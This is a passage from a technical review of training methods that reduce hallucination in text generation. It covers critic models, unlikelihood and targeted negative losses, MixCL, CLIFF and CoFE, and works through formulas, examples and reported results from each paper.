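| Likely next word from a model that has not seen the data | The A-Rosa Luna powers | 29% | 0.859 |
| Likely next word from the generator | The A-Rosa Luna is supplied | 37% | 0.834 |
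| The generator's own text from where it leaves the reference | The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m long | 37% | 0.839 |

The critics trained on random words or on a model without access to the data removed about a quarter of the major hallucinations. Those trained on the generator's output barely helped, probably because many of their negatives were not errors. For example, the true statement that the ship is 125.8 metres long counted as a negative because the reference began differently. Such examples teach the critic to penalise paraphrases.

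The evidence for the better critics is moderate, since a difference of ten or eleven texts out of 100 could partly be due to chance. The entailment gains also favour these critics but are small. On OpenDialKG, the critic trained on random last words raised the entailment score from 0.748 to 0.796. Three of the other four made little difference or lowered it, and the critic trained on a model without access to the data lowered it to 0.713. BLEU also fell from 11.74 to 9.67 with the best critic on this dataset, although Lango and Dušek saw no loss of quality when they read the output. On WebNLG, annotators marked fewer texts as disfluent with the better critics, but their agreement on fluency was close to chance.

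The critic slows generation and, unlike a mask, guarantees nothing. It also cannot introduce a supported word that is not among the generator's five most probable tokens.

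## Penalising hallucinated words

Lango and Dušek's critic evaluates candidate words every time the system generates a text. An alternative is to train the model to give false words a lower probability, so that generation runs at its normal speed. This requires a loss that penalises particular tokens.

### The unlikelihood loss

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced such a loss to stop models from repeating themselves. For a token $c$ that the model should not write at position $t$, it is

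$$\mathcal L_{\text{UL}}=-\log\big(1-P(c\mid y_{<t},x)\big)$$

This loss falls as a false token becomes less probable, the reverse of the ordinary loss. If a false token has a probability of 0.6, the loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. At a probability of 0.1, it is only about 0.11, so training concentrates on false words that the model is likely to write.

The loss doesn't specify which token should replace the false one. Suppose the text so far is "Anna Berg joined Norvik in", and the model gives "2021" a probability of 0.6, "2020" 0.3 and the correct "2019" 0.1. The model computes these probabilities from scores. A training step that penalises "2021" raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. If the step size is 1 and the scores can change freely, the probabilities become 0.36 for "2021", 0.51 for "2020" and 0.13 for "2019". The correct year is slightly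 more probable than before, but the most probable year is now "2020", which is also false.

Welleck and colleagues had less of this problem because they knew the correct next token and rewarded it at the same position. But their own analysis shows that the scores of irrelevant tokens also rise when the penalised token has a probability above 0.5 and the reward and penalty have equal weight. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises the loss for promoting irrelevant tokens. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) argues that the correct token can even lose probability in such cases. That seems mistaken, since with equal weights the formula of Welleck and colleagues raises the correct token's score more than any other. The argument rests on the assumption that training shrinks the gradient, but training follows the gradient to reduce the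 loss.

The correct replacement for a hallucinated token is often unknown. For example, an annotator can mark "a software firm" as unsupported without knowing what Norvik does.

### Harmless words in false texts

Penalising every token of a bad text is the easiest way to use the loss, but most of those tokens are harmless. In "Anna Berg joined Norvik in 2021", only the year is wrong. Penalising the whole sentence also makes the model less likely to write "Anna Berg joined Norvik", which a faithful summary may need.

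Hallucinated spans are usually short. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts 13,277 of them in RAGTruth, a set of model outputs in which annotators marked the unsupported text. Their median length is five tokens, and they make up about 5% of the 2.3 million tokens in all outputs, including those with no errors. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, looked only at unfaithful summaries and found that between 8% and 43% of the tokens were hallucinated, depending on the model and dataset.

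Researchers still penalise whole texts when they can't locate the error. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied the unlikelihood loss to every token of wrong solutions that a model considered probable. The loss had to have a small weight because a large one can destabilise training. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was slightly lower with the penalty than without it, at 25.6% against 26.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 37.0% against 38.8% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The penalty was also meant to keep the model's solutions varied before reinforcement learning, but these results give no evidence that penalising whole texts removes errors.

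### MixCL: false spans inside a true text

In *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2022) avoid the problem by creating texts in which they know which words are wrong. Their method, MixCL, trains BART to write replies for Wizard of Wikipedia without the snippets, as in the KILM experiments.

They use "intrinsic" for false statements and "extrinsic" for irrelevant ones, which differs from the usage of Ji and colleagues. For example, if a user asks how many teams play in the NFL, a true account of the history of football is an extrinsic hallucination. They judged 24% of 200 replies from ordinary BART to be intrinsic hallucinations and 27% to be extrinsic.

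For each conversation, MixCL starts from the snippet that the human speaker used, which it treats as true and relevant. It then collects negative snippets from two sources. A search tool finds Wikipedia passages that resemble the conversation but are not the right ones. The model also generates statements, and an entailment classifier keeps only those that the true snippet does not support. This filter can wrongly keep a true statement as a negative because the snippet doesn't mention it, a problem that also affected some of Lango and Dušek's critic models.

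Next, a program extracts two kinds of span from the true and negative snippets: named entities, which Sun and colleagues associate with false statements, and grammatical phrases, which they associate with irrelevant ones. It then replaces one span in the true snippet with a span of the same type from a negative. In their example, the true snippet is about the footballer Thierry Henry, who "was born and raised in Paris", and the program replaces "Paris" with "Montreal, Quebec, Canada".

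The loss treats the two kinds of token in the mixed text $\tilde z$ differently:

$$\ell_{\text{mix}}=-\sum_{j}\Big[\phi_j\log P(\tilde z_j\mid\tilde z_{<j},x)+(1-\phi_j)\log\big(1-P(\tilde z_j\mid\tilde z_{<j},x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the conversation, and $\phi_j$ is 1 for a token from the true snippet and 0 for a token from the swapped span. The first term is the ordinary log loss and the second is the unlikelihood loss. Each true snippet is mixed with eight negatives. Training also uses the ordinary loss on the human reply. At first, it adds BART's original pretraining loss on Wikipedia to limit forgetting.

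The penalty covers every token of the swapped span, including some that are correct in their context. After "Montreal", for instance, the loss penalises "Quebec", although Montreal is in Quebec.

### Rewarding true words after a false one

The loss also rewards the true tokens after the swap, even though the text before them is now false. In the Henry example this hardly matters, because the swapped span ends the sentence. But suppose the true snippet is "Anna Berg joined Norvik in 2019" and the program replaces "Anna Berg" with "Lars Holm". The loss penalises "Lars" and "Holm", then rewards "joined Norvik in 2019" as their continuation. If the model later correctly begins a sentence with "Lars Holm", this training has made it more likely to complete the sentence falsely.

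*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) analysed a similar effect in scheduled sampling, which sometimes replaces earlier tokens with the model's own choices but keeps the original next token as the target. Huszár showed that if every earlier token is replaced, the best strategy is to ignore the preceding text and predict each token from its position alone. The effect should be weaker in MixCL, which swaps a single span and leaves the conversation unchanged, but it would still push the model to rely less on what it has just written.

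Huszár accepts that such a model may recover better from its mistakes, which could be useful. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often justified a wrong answer with further false claims, although they could identify 67% and 87% of their own mistakes, respectively, when asked separately. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how much more likely an unsupported claim is after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio rose from 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. A model that attends less to its last claim might be less likely to follow one false claim with another.

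There is better evidence for training on corrections. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that models pretrained on synthetic mathematics problems did better when the solutions included immediately corrected mistakes than when the same amount of data had no errors. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) trains a model to continue from its own faulty reasoning to a correct solution, and computes the loss only on the continuation so that the mistake is not reinforced. MixCL's texts contain no corrections, and each sentence continues as if the swapped words were right. Sun and colleagues did not test a version that ignores the tokens after the swap, so the net effect of training on those tokens is unknown.

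### What MixCL achieved

The first table gives knowledge F1, the word overlap between reply and snippet, on a 100-point scale. "Seen" topics also occur in the training conversations.

| Version | Seen topics | Unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| Full MixCL | 22.3 | 18.0 |
| Without model-generated negatives | 21.7 | 17.5 |
| Random negatives | 20.8 | 17.4 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 19.1 | 16.9 |

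The contrastive loss added 3.2 points on seen topics and 1.1 on unseen ones. On seen topics, about half of the gain came from using random negatives, and the rest came from choosing more confusing ones.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the penalty. The contrastive loss also trains the model to write the true tokens of the snippets, so removing the loss removes that training too. That training alone could raise a score that measures overlap with the snippets. A version that kept the reward for true tokens and dropped the penalty would separate the two effects, but Sun and colleagues don't report one.

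The human evaluation is more informative. Three experts used Google to check the facts in 100 replies on seen topics and 100 on unseen ones. Each score is the share of verdicts that were "factual".

| System | Seen topics | Unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| MixCL | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| KnowBART (BART with selected passages) | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Human replies | 0.98 | 0.95 |

On seen topics, MixCL cut the share of non-factual verdicts from 24% to 11%. On unseen topics the share fell from 18% to 13%, a difference of about 15 verdicts out of 300, which could be chance. This suggests that much of the benefit came from learning more about the training topics, and less from a general tendency to invent fewer facts. KnowBART, which reads passages before it replies, kept its accuracy on unseen topics. MixCL's practical advantage is speed, since it needs no search and ran about five times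 as fast as the best systems that use search.

### Changing as little else as possible

Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, address the question of where the probability should go. They want the model to stop writing flagged tokens but otherwise to behave as before. They let the original model write summaries, flag the unwanted tokens in them, and define a target for every position $t$:

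$$P^{\text{new}}_t(v)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}0&\text{if token } v \text{ is flagged at position } t\\P^{\text{orig}}_t(v)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The new model then learns to match these targets:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_t w_t\,D\big(P^{\text{new}}_t\,\|\,P_{\theta,t}\big)$$

$D$ measures the difference between two distributions, and the weight $w_t$ is $\alpha$ at flagged positions and 1 elsewhere. At unflagged positions, the target is the original model's distribution.

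For the years in the earlier example, flagging "2021" gives a target of 0.75 for "2020" and 0.25 for "2019". These two years keep their ratio of three to one, so the target still favours "2020", which is also false. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi acknowledge that their method could make similar unflagged errors more common. A second round can flag "2020" as well, and the order of the rounds doesn't affect the final target.

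The target is the distribution that constrained decoding produces when it masks a token. Like constrained decoding, it therefore leaves the probability of earlier tokens unchanged, even if almost every possible continuation is false.

The loss still includes the tokens after a flagged one. Strictly, these tokens are irrelevant because the new model should never reach them, but including them helped keep the new model close to the original. Unlike in MixCL, the target is whatever the original model would have written next, so this does not teach the new model to complete a false beginning with words from a true text. It may, however, preserve an existing tendency to build on errors.

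### Results on XSum

They tested the method on T5, an encoder-decoder with 220 million parameters. After ordinary training on XSum, 21.3% of its summaries contained a hallucination, as measured by a program that looks for names, dates and other entities that do not appear in the article.

The table compares methods at settings that removed at least three quarters of the hallucinations. All three methods use the ordinary log loss on unflagged tokens, and gradient ascent reverses the sign of that loss on flagged tokens. BLEU measures similarity to the original model's summaries, and the last two columns count obvious faults in the test summaries.

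| Method | Summaries with hallucinations | BLEU | Repeated words | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.3% | 100 | 76 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.1% | 32.8 | 1,297 | 92 |
| Unlikelihood | 3.4% | 50.3 | 127 | 324 |
| Targeted negative training | 3.7% | 49.2 | 99 | 67 |

Unlikelihood did slightly better on both hallucination and similarity, so the targeted method's advantage at this level is cleaner text. Removing the flagged summaries from the training data was less effective than any of these. The retrained model still hallucinated in 9.4% of its summaries, and its BLEU score was only 35.9.

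Other variants match the original model's full distribution at unflagged positions instead of using the log loss. These stayed much closer to the original model when they removed fewer hallucinations, but struggled to remove most hallucinations. The area under the curve of similarity against reduction was 55.5 for the best targeted variants and 44.6 for the other two methods. On a 1-billion-parameter version of PaLM 2, the targeted variants had the better trade-off only up to a 50% reduction. Beyond that, the older losses preserved more similarity but introduced many more obvious faults.

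The hallucination rates are weak evidence. The program would flag "Anna Berg joined Norvik in 2020", but not the same sentence with "2021", because that year occurs elsewhere in the source. It would also miss "a software firm" and "Anna Berg founded Norvik". Cao and Wang's annotators found extrinsic errors in more than half of BART's XSum summaries, so T5's 21.3% is probably an undercount. The same program set the training labels and scored the results, so a model could improve its score by mentioning fewer names. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi say they aimed to test how precisely training can change a model, not to solve hallucination.

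### Span penalties in large language models

The study by Huang, Yan and colleagues applies span penalties to four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models summarised news articles and chat conversations from the SAMSum dataset, and GPT-4o marked the unfaithful spans. This produced about 112,000 labelled summaries, in which the errors come from the models themselves rather than from artificial swaps as in MixCL.

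All the methods train on the faithful summaries with the ordinary loss. In the unfaithful ones, gradient ascent and unlikelihood apply only to the marked tokens, and the rest have no loss. True words after a false one are therefore neither rewarded nor penalised. The third method, task vector negation, works on the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+(1-\epsilon)\,\tau_{\text{faithful}}-\epsilon\,\tau_{\text{unfaithful}}$$

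Each $\tau$ is the change in the weights from fine-tuning the base model on one kind of summary. Subtracting the second $\tau$ is meant to remove what the model learned from the unfaithful examples.

The table gives consistency scores from G-Eval, in which GPT-4o grades summaries on a five-point scale. The baseline learns from the faithful summaries alone.

| Model and dataset | Baseline | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vectors |
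|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAMSum | 4.04 | 4.09 | 4.17 | 4.01 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, XSum | 3.88 | 3.84 | 4.10 | 3.74 |
| OLMo 2 7B, SAMSum | 4.53 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 4.73 |
| OLMo 2 7B, XSum | 4.38 | 4.42 | 4.60 | 4.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAMSum | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 4.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, XSum | 4.59 | 4.63 | 4.70 | 4.69 |

Unlikelihood beat the baseline for every model and dataset, by 0.06 to 0.24 points, and had the highest score in ten of the twelve combinations. Its lead is less clear for larger models. For Llama 3.1 8B, task vectors scored highest on all three datasets under AlignScore, a consistency metric that doesn't use GPT-4o. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, task vectors scored below the baseline on G-Eval.

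Unlikelihood was also the least sensitive to the weight of the unfaithful examples. It still improved summaries at a weight of 0.7, while gradient ascent worked only at about 0.01 and could destroy the model's ability to write coherent text at higher weights. This is because the two methods push down a false token's score by different amounts. If the token has probability $p$, the gradient on its score has size $1-p$ under gradient ascent and $p$ under unlikelihood. When the probability has fallen to 0.01, the gradient is still 0.99 under gradient ascent but only 0.01 under unlikelihood.

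These gains are in addition to those from removing unfaithful summaries from the training data, so the marked spans do seem to help. But GPT-4o both labelled the errors and graded the results, and it may miss the same mistakes in both roles. AlignScore reduces this concern but doesn't replace human judges, and the study did not check whether the models copied more. It also left out preference optimisation and contrastive training, although Cao and Wang had already tested unlikelihood against their contrastive method, CLIFF.

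### When a program can recognise the false words

Labels are more reliable when a program can look up the answer. When language models write code, they sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) checks each name against the official list of Python packages. Its loss rewards real names, penalises invented ones, and applies an ordinary log loss to all other tokens.

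On a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the penalty and reward together cut the share of invented names from 21.2% to 2.6%. The penalty alone cut it to 12.4% and the reward alone to 12.1%. The reward helps shift probability from invented names to real ones. For one prompt, the invented packages "wsgi" and "asgi" almost disappeared while the real "uvicorn" became nearly certain. An early version with no loss on the other tokens severely damaged the model's coding ability. Huang, Yan and colleagues may have avoided such damage because their models also trained on complete faithful summaries.

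The test prompts were rewordings of the 20 training prompts, so the result shows that the change holds for new phrasings but not that it extends to new tasks. On a 16-billion-parameter model, the share of invented names fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the average coding score dropped from 77.4 to 73.2. Spracklen and colleagues limit the method to errors with clear boundaries, such as package names, and exclude errors that spread across a whole clause.

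## Contrasting whole texts with hallucinated ones

Contrastive training needs only a label for each whole text, whereas penalising false words requires a person or a program to mark them. The model processes good and bad summaries of the same article, and the loss falls as its internal vectors for the good summaries move closer together and further from those for the bad ones. Cao and Wang's method, CLIFF, trains BART and PEGASUS this way, and several later papers use it as a baseline.

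### Errors begin with improbable words

Before designing the method, Cao and Wang studied the errors their annotators had marked in 600 summaries. On XSum, 44.0% of PEGASUS's summaries and 58.7% of BART's contained extrinsic errors. Cao and Wang found that extrinsic errors in names and numbers tended to begin with a low-probability token. For example, BART wrongly wrote that the footballer Wayne Rooney's testimonial match was against Manchester City, and the first token of "Manchester City" had a probability of only 0.10.

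The article did not give Rooney's first name either, but BART supplied it correctly, with a probability of 0.92. The model's confidence therefore helps indicate which additions are true, which cannot be determined by comparing them with the article. Only the first token's probability is useful for this, because later tokens of an error are usually easy to guess and so have high probabilities, as "City" does after "Manchester".

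### Four ways to make a false summary

CLIFF needs several false summaries for each article, and Cao and Wang tried four ways of producing them. In the examples, the reference is "Holm founded Norvik and left in 2021".

| Method | Procedure | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Replace an entity in the reference with another of the same type from the article | Berg founded Norvik and left in 2021 |
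| Mask-and-fill | Hide an entity and let BART fill the gap without the article | Holm founded a church in Bergen and left in 2021 |
| Regeneration | Give a trained summariser the article and the reference up to an entity, and let it continue | Holm founded Norvik in Oslo with his brother |
| Low-confidence output | Let a trained summariser write its own summary, and keep it if a name or number begins with an improbable token | Norvik founder Erik Holm has left the company |

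Entity swaps imitate intrinsic errors. In the annotated summaries, more than 55% of these errors involved a named entity. Swaps cannot produce extrinsic errors because the new entity always comes from the article. Mask-and-fill can produce them, but the result may drift off topic, as with the church in Bergen, and is then easy to recognise. Regeneration stays closer to the article. Mask-and-fill and regeneration each have a second version that targets a grammatical relation, such as the one between "founded" and "Norvik", so the verb can change too.

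Cao and Wang set the probability threshold for low-confidence outputs at 0.21, which best matched the errors marked by hand, with F1 scores of 74.0 on XSum and 40.5 on CNN/DailyMail. If these scores count whole summaries rather than marked spans, the XSum score is about what flagging every summary would achieve, since 58.7% of the summaries contain extrinsic errors.

### The contrastive loss

The loss needs at least two good summaries per article. One is the reference, and the other is a paraphrase that a program makes by translating the reference into German and back. Cao and Wang discard the paraphrase if it introduces a new named entity. With $P$ for the good summaries and $N$ for the false ones, the loss for an article is

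$$\ell_{\text{cl}}=-\frac{1}{\binom{|P|}{2}}\sum_{\substack{i,j\in P\\ i\neq j}}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in P\cup N,\;k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_k)/\tau)}$$

The vector $h_i$ represents summary $i$. It is the average of the decoder's final vectors over all tokens, passed through a small extra network. The similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and ranges from −1 to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity count, and CLIFF sets it to 1.

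Suppose the reference has a similarity of 0.9 to its paraphrase, and 0.8 and 0.6 to two false summaries. The exponentials are 2.46, 2.23 and 1.82, so the paraphrase has 38% of the total and the loss for this pair is −ln 0.38, or about 0.97. If training lowers the similarities of the false summaries to 0.2 and 0.0, the paraphrase's share rises to 53% and the loss falls to about 0.64.

At this temperature, the loss cannot fall below 0.24, its value when the similarity is 1 to the paraphrase and −1 to both false summaries. Training therefore keeps pushing away false summaries that the model can already distinguish easily. The push on a false summary with a similarity of 0.8 is only 2.2 times as strong as on one with a similarity of 0. At a temperature of 0.1, it would be about 3,000 times as strong, so nearly all the training would go into the most confusing examples.

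CLIFF adds this contrastive loss to the ordinary log loss on the reference, with equal weight. The contrastive loss contains no token probabilities, so it doesn't directly penalise the harmless words in a false summary, such as "founded Norvik". It affects the text only because the decoder vectors it averages also determine the next token. But the loss can also fall without making "Berg" less probable, for example if the extra network alone learns to separate the summaries. Cao and Wang kept the extra network because models trained without it produced more nonsensical and repetitive text.

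### Results with BART

The table compares CLIFF with unlikelihood training on the same false summaries from XSum. Ordinary BART scored 33.09 on QuestEval and 37.14 on ROUGE-L.

| False summaries | Unlikelihood, QuestEval | CLIFF, QuestEval | CLIFF, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | 32.90 | 33.30 | 35.60 |
| Mask-and-fill, entities | 33.21 | 33.32 | 36.02 |
| Mask-and-fill, relations | 33.18 | 33.35 | 35.86 |
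| Regeneration, entities | 32.41 | 33.15 | 36.32 |
| Regeneration, relations | 30.86 | 33.22 | 36.21 |
| Low-confidence outputs | 32.01 | 33.35 | 36.19 |

Across two datasets and seven kinds of false summary, including those made for training FactCC, CLIFF scored higher on QuestEval than unlikelihood training in 12 of 14 comparisons using BART and 11 of 14 using PEGASUS. Unlikelihood training did worst with regenerated relations and low-confidence outputs, which resemble the model's normal writing, probably because Cao and Wang penalised every token of a false summary, including the harmless ones. The comparison therefore does not show that CLIFF would beat an unlikelihood loss limited to the false words.

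The human evaluation covered 100 articles from each dataset. Each cell gives the percentage of verdicts in which the new summary was better than ordinary BART's, then the percentage in which it was worse.

| Training | XSum, factual | XSum, informative | CNN/DailyMail, factual | CNN/DailyMail, informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood, mask-and-fill | 26.3 / 11.7 | 6.3 / 13.0 | 17.3 / 3.0 | 18.0 / 11.0 |
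| CLIFF, summaries of other articles | 21.7 / 10.3 | 5.3 / 14.7 | 20.7 / 2.3 | 17.3 / 8.0 |
| CLIFF, low-confidence outputs | 31.3 / 7.0 | 8.7 / 13.0 | 20.0 / 2.3 | 15.7 / 8.7 |

When CLIFF uses low-confidence outputs as negative examples, its loss of informativeness on XSum amounts to 13 of 300 verdicts, which could be due to chance. On CNN/DailyMail, contrasting the reference with summaries of unrelated articles worked just as well, so the gain there did not depend on hallucinated examples. On XSum, unrelated summaries achieved about half the factuality margin that hallucinated ones did.

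The judges also recorded whether each correction deleted the false content or replaced it, and CLIFF supplied the right fact more often than unlikelihood training or reranking did. For an article about a former member of the UDR, ordinary BART expanded the abbreviation as "Ulster Unionist Party", while CLIFF correctly wrote "Ulster Defence Regiment". However, CLIFF's XSum summaries contained slightly fewer true additions from outside the article.

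### A small gain in score and a clear preference

The judges' preference is compatible with a QuestEval gain of only 0.26 points. The judges called 61.7% of the comparisons ties, so most summaries did not change in factuality. QuestEval is also a harmonic mean of accuracy and coverage, which stays close to the smaller of the two. Coverage is low for a one-sentence summary, so much of a gain in accuracy does not show in the score.

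Suppose a summary scores 0.60 for accuracy and 0.22 for coverage, which gives a QuestEval score of 32.2. Correcting a name raises its accuracy to 0.70 but its QuestEval score only to 33.5. If a net 24 of every 100 summaries improve this much, matching the judges' margin, the average rises by about 0.3 points. The accuracy and coverage values are invented, but they show how a gain of 0.26 can accompany a noticeable reduction in errors.

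However, the human comparison may overstate the improvement. Cao and Wang highlighted the errors in ordinary BART's summaries for the judges, but not those in the new summaries. This makes a corrected error easier to notice than a new one. The highlighting should matter less for comparisons among the new systems, which all had the same advantage.

An independent test found less benefit from CLIFF. Wang, Ladhak and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Faithfulness by Augmenting Negative Summaries from Fake Documents*, retrained CLIFF and had three crowd workers judge each of 100 XSum summaries separately. By majority vote, 68% of CLIFF's summaries were faithful, compared with 64% for ordinary BART. But each system received 192 "supported" votes out of 300, so the difference depends on how the votes were spread across summaries. On WikiHow, CLIFF did worse than ordinary BART, at 83% against 87%.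 Judging summaries one at a time is less sensitive than comparing them side by side, so a modest benefit on XSum remains plausible.

Automatic scores from other groups are inconclusive. *Towards Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) reports a QuestEval score of 22.91 for CLIFF on XSum and 20.36 for BART, a gain ten times as large as Cao and Wang's. SimCLS scored 22.97 in the same comparison, although it is trained to rank summaries by ROUGE rather than by factuality. Ordinary BART's score also varies widely between papers, with 33.09 in Cao and Wang's test and 45.22 in Wang and colleagues' test. QuestEval scores from different papers are therefore no more comparable than FactCC scores.

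### Negatives that the model finds probable

In *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) investigated which false summaries are most useful for training a model. They used PRIMERA, an encoder-decoder for long documents, to summarise hospital records and papers in chemistry and biomedicine. For each document, they produced a pool of candidate summaries and trained on two good and two false ones, with a contrastive loss like CLIFF's. Only the method of picking these four varied between experiments.

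The "hard" selection took the false summaries to which the model assigned the highest probability and the good ones to which it assigned the lowest. The "easy" selection did the reverse. The table shows the change in faithfulness relative to the model before contrastive training. Faithfulness is measured by combining three automatic scores, in units of their standard deviation.

| Selection | Hospital records | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Average |
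|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.177 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.083 |
| Random | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.165 | 0.128 |
| Hard | 0.174 | 0.215 | 0.147 | 0.179 |

Hard examples were best on average, but mainly because of their results on chemistry. They did no better than easy ones on hospital records, and random selection was slightly better on biomedical papers. Adams and colleagues describe their findings as trends and do not claim causation.

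Trained chemists then marked errors in summaries of 25 chemistry papers. Contrastive training with hard examples reduced the average from 3.24 errors per summary to 1.90. Intrinsic errors fell from 2.00 to 1.10 and extrinsic ones from 1.24 to 0.81. The chemists also ranked three systems by relevance, with 1 as the best rank, and the average rank worsened from 2.04 to 2.12. The sample is small, but the experts found a large drop in errors and only a slight loss of relevance.

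These results may help explain why low-confidence summaries worked well as negatives in CLIFF. Each contains an improbable name or number, but beam search selected it because the text as a whole was probable, so the error is one the model might well make.

### Negatives that are not false

A model's own outputs make realistic negatives, but many of them are correct. Wang and colleagues had crowd workers check CLIFF's low-confidence negatives for 100 XSum articles, and the workers judged 60% of them faithful. Under the same procedure, 64% of ordinary BART's test summaries were judged faithful, so filtering by confidence barely selected for errors. The workers were probably lenient, since Cao and Wang's annotators had found extrinsic errors in most of BART's XSum summaries. Even so, a large share of the supposed negatives may be good summaries that training pushes away from the reference.

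Wang and colleagues' own method, CoFE, makes false summaries from fake articles. They train one model to expand a summary into an article, which forces it to invent details. Given "Holm founded Norvik and left in 2021", it might write that Holm left after a dispute with the board. An ordinary summariser then turns the fake article into "Norvik founder quits after boardroom dispute", which the real article does not support. The workers judged only 19% of these negatives faithful on XSum, 34% on Gigaword and 32% on WikiHow. They judged 40% of CLIFF's negatives faithful on Gigaword and 39% on WikiHow.

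CoFE does not use a contrastive loss. It trains one model to write both kinds of summary with the ordinary log loss, and a marker at the start of the input indicates which kind to write. In use, the marker always requests a faithful summary. Wang and colleagues also exchanged the negatives between the two methods, with these QuestEval scores on XSum:

| Negatives | CLIFF's loss | CoFE's markers |
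|---|---|---|
| CLIFF's, 60% judged faithful | 45.48 | 45.23 |
| From fake articles, 19% judged faithful | 45.33 | 45.54 |

Cleaner negatives helped the marker method but not CLIFF. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss is sensitive to the number of negatives, and CoFE produces only one per article. In the human evaluation, summaries from CoFE and CLIFF were both rated 68% faithful. Reducing false labels by two thirds did not visibly improve the final summaries, perhaps because the evaluation was too small to detect a gain.

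False labels can be even more common in other tasks. *Trainable Hard Negative Examples in Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Abstractive Summarization* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies how to train summarisers without reference summaries. An earlier system for this task, SCR, uses the source document as the positive example and creates negatives by editing it with simple rules, such as deleting a sentence or swapping entities. Three annotators checked 100 of these negatives and considered only 25% truly negative. They labelled nearly 40% as false negatives, meaning that the edited document still matched the summary.

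In one example, an article about the basketball player LeBron James leaving a game with cramp, the program deleted a sentence about Michael Jordan playing with influenza in 1997, which made no difference to what a summary should contain. The 25% figure doesn't carry over to CLIFF, which edits short references instead of long documents. Changing a name in a one-sentence summary usually makes it false, although changing "Holm" to "Lars Holm" would not.

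### Negatives made by the training itself

Some methods avoid writing false texts and compute negative vectors directly. Lee, Lee and Hwang (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Conditional Text Generation*, start from the decoder's vectors for the reference, $H$, and shift them slightly in the direction that most reduces the reference's probability:

$$\tilde H=H-\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},\qquad g=\nabla_H\log P(y\mid x)$$

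The small number $\epsilon$ sets the size of the shift. The new vectors stay close to the original but represent something the model scores as a much worse match. Lee and colleagues argue that summaries of other articles are too easy as negatives, because a pretrained model can distinguish most of them before any contrastive training. On XSum, their small T5 model scored 36.10 on ROUGE-1 after ordinary training, 36.34 with summaries of other articles as negatives and 37.72 with the shifted vectors.

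The shifted vectors do not seem to represent plausible hallucinations. When Lee and colleagues turned one back into words, the sentence "An ancient board game has been found in a Chinese Tomb" became a meaningless string about America, Africa and geographical countries. Their automatic tests measured overlap with references rather than faithfulness, so the gain is weak evidence that hallucination decreased.

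Zhuang and colleagues instead train a second network to produce negative vectors that maximise the contrastive loss, while the summariser learns to lower it, so the negatives become harder as the summariser improves. Of the negative vectors, 86.1% were closer to documents with swapped entities than to paraphrases, which suggests that most represent real differences in content. Human ratings of factual consistency rose from 2.90 out of 5 with SCR to 3.47, a substantial gain for training without references and almost the 3.54 given to human-written summaries. However, they still found factual errors in some of the output, and nobody can read the negative vectors to check them.

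### Contrasts in the encoder and at single words

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *CO2Sum*, place contrasts in two parts of BART. In the encoder, the loss makes the article's vector more similar to the reference's vector than to that of a false summary. In the decoder, it compares the right and wrong words only at the positions $R$ where the two summaries differ:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dec}}=\max\Big\{0,\;\eta+\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R}\big(\log P(\text{wrong}_t)-\log P(\text{right}_t)\big)\Big\}$$

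Suppose the program replaces "Holm" with "Berg", and the model gives "Holm" a probability of 0.5 and "Berg" 0.3. The log-probability of "Berg" minus that of "Holm" is −0.51, so with a margin $\eta$ of 1, the loss is 0.49. It reaches zero once "Holm" is about 2.7 times as probable as "Berg". Unlike the unlikelihood loss, this one specifies which word should gain probability relative to the false one.

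The program chooses which words to replace by using a language model to find the parts of the reference that help most in predicting the article's next sentence. It then substitutes similar words from the article. Small changes worked best. On QAGS, a question-answering score, the decoder loss raised BART's result on CNN/DailyMail from 70.15 to 73.22 when the program replaced 15% of the words. When it replaced 40%, the result was 69.79. Applying the loss at every position instead of only the changed ones gave 71.57.

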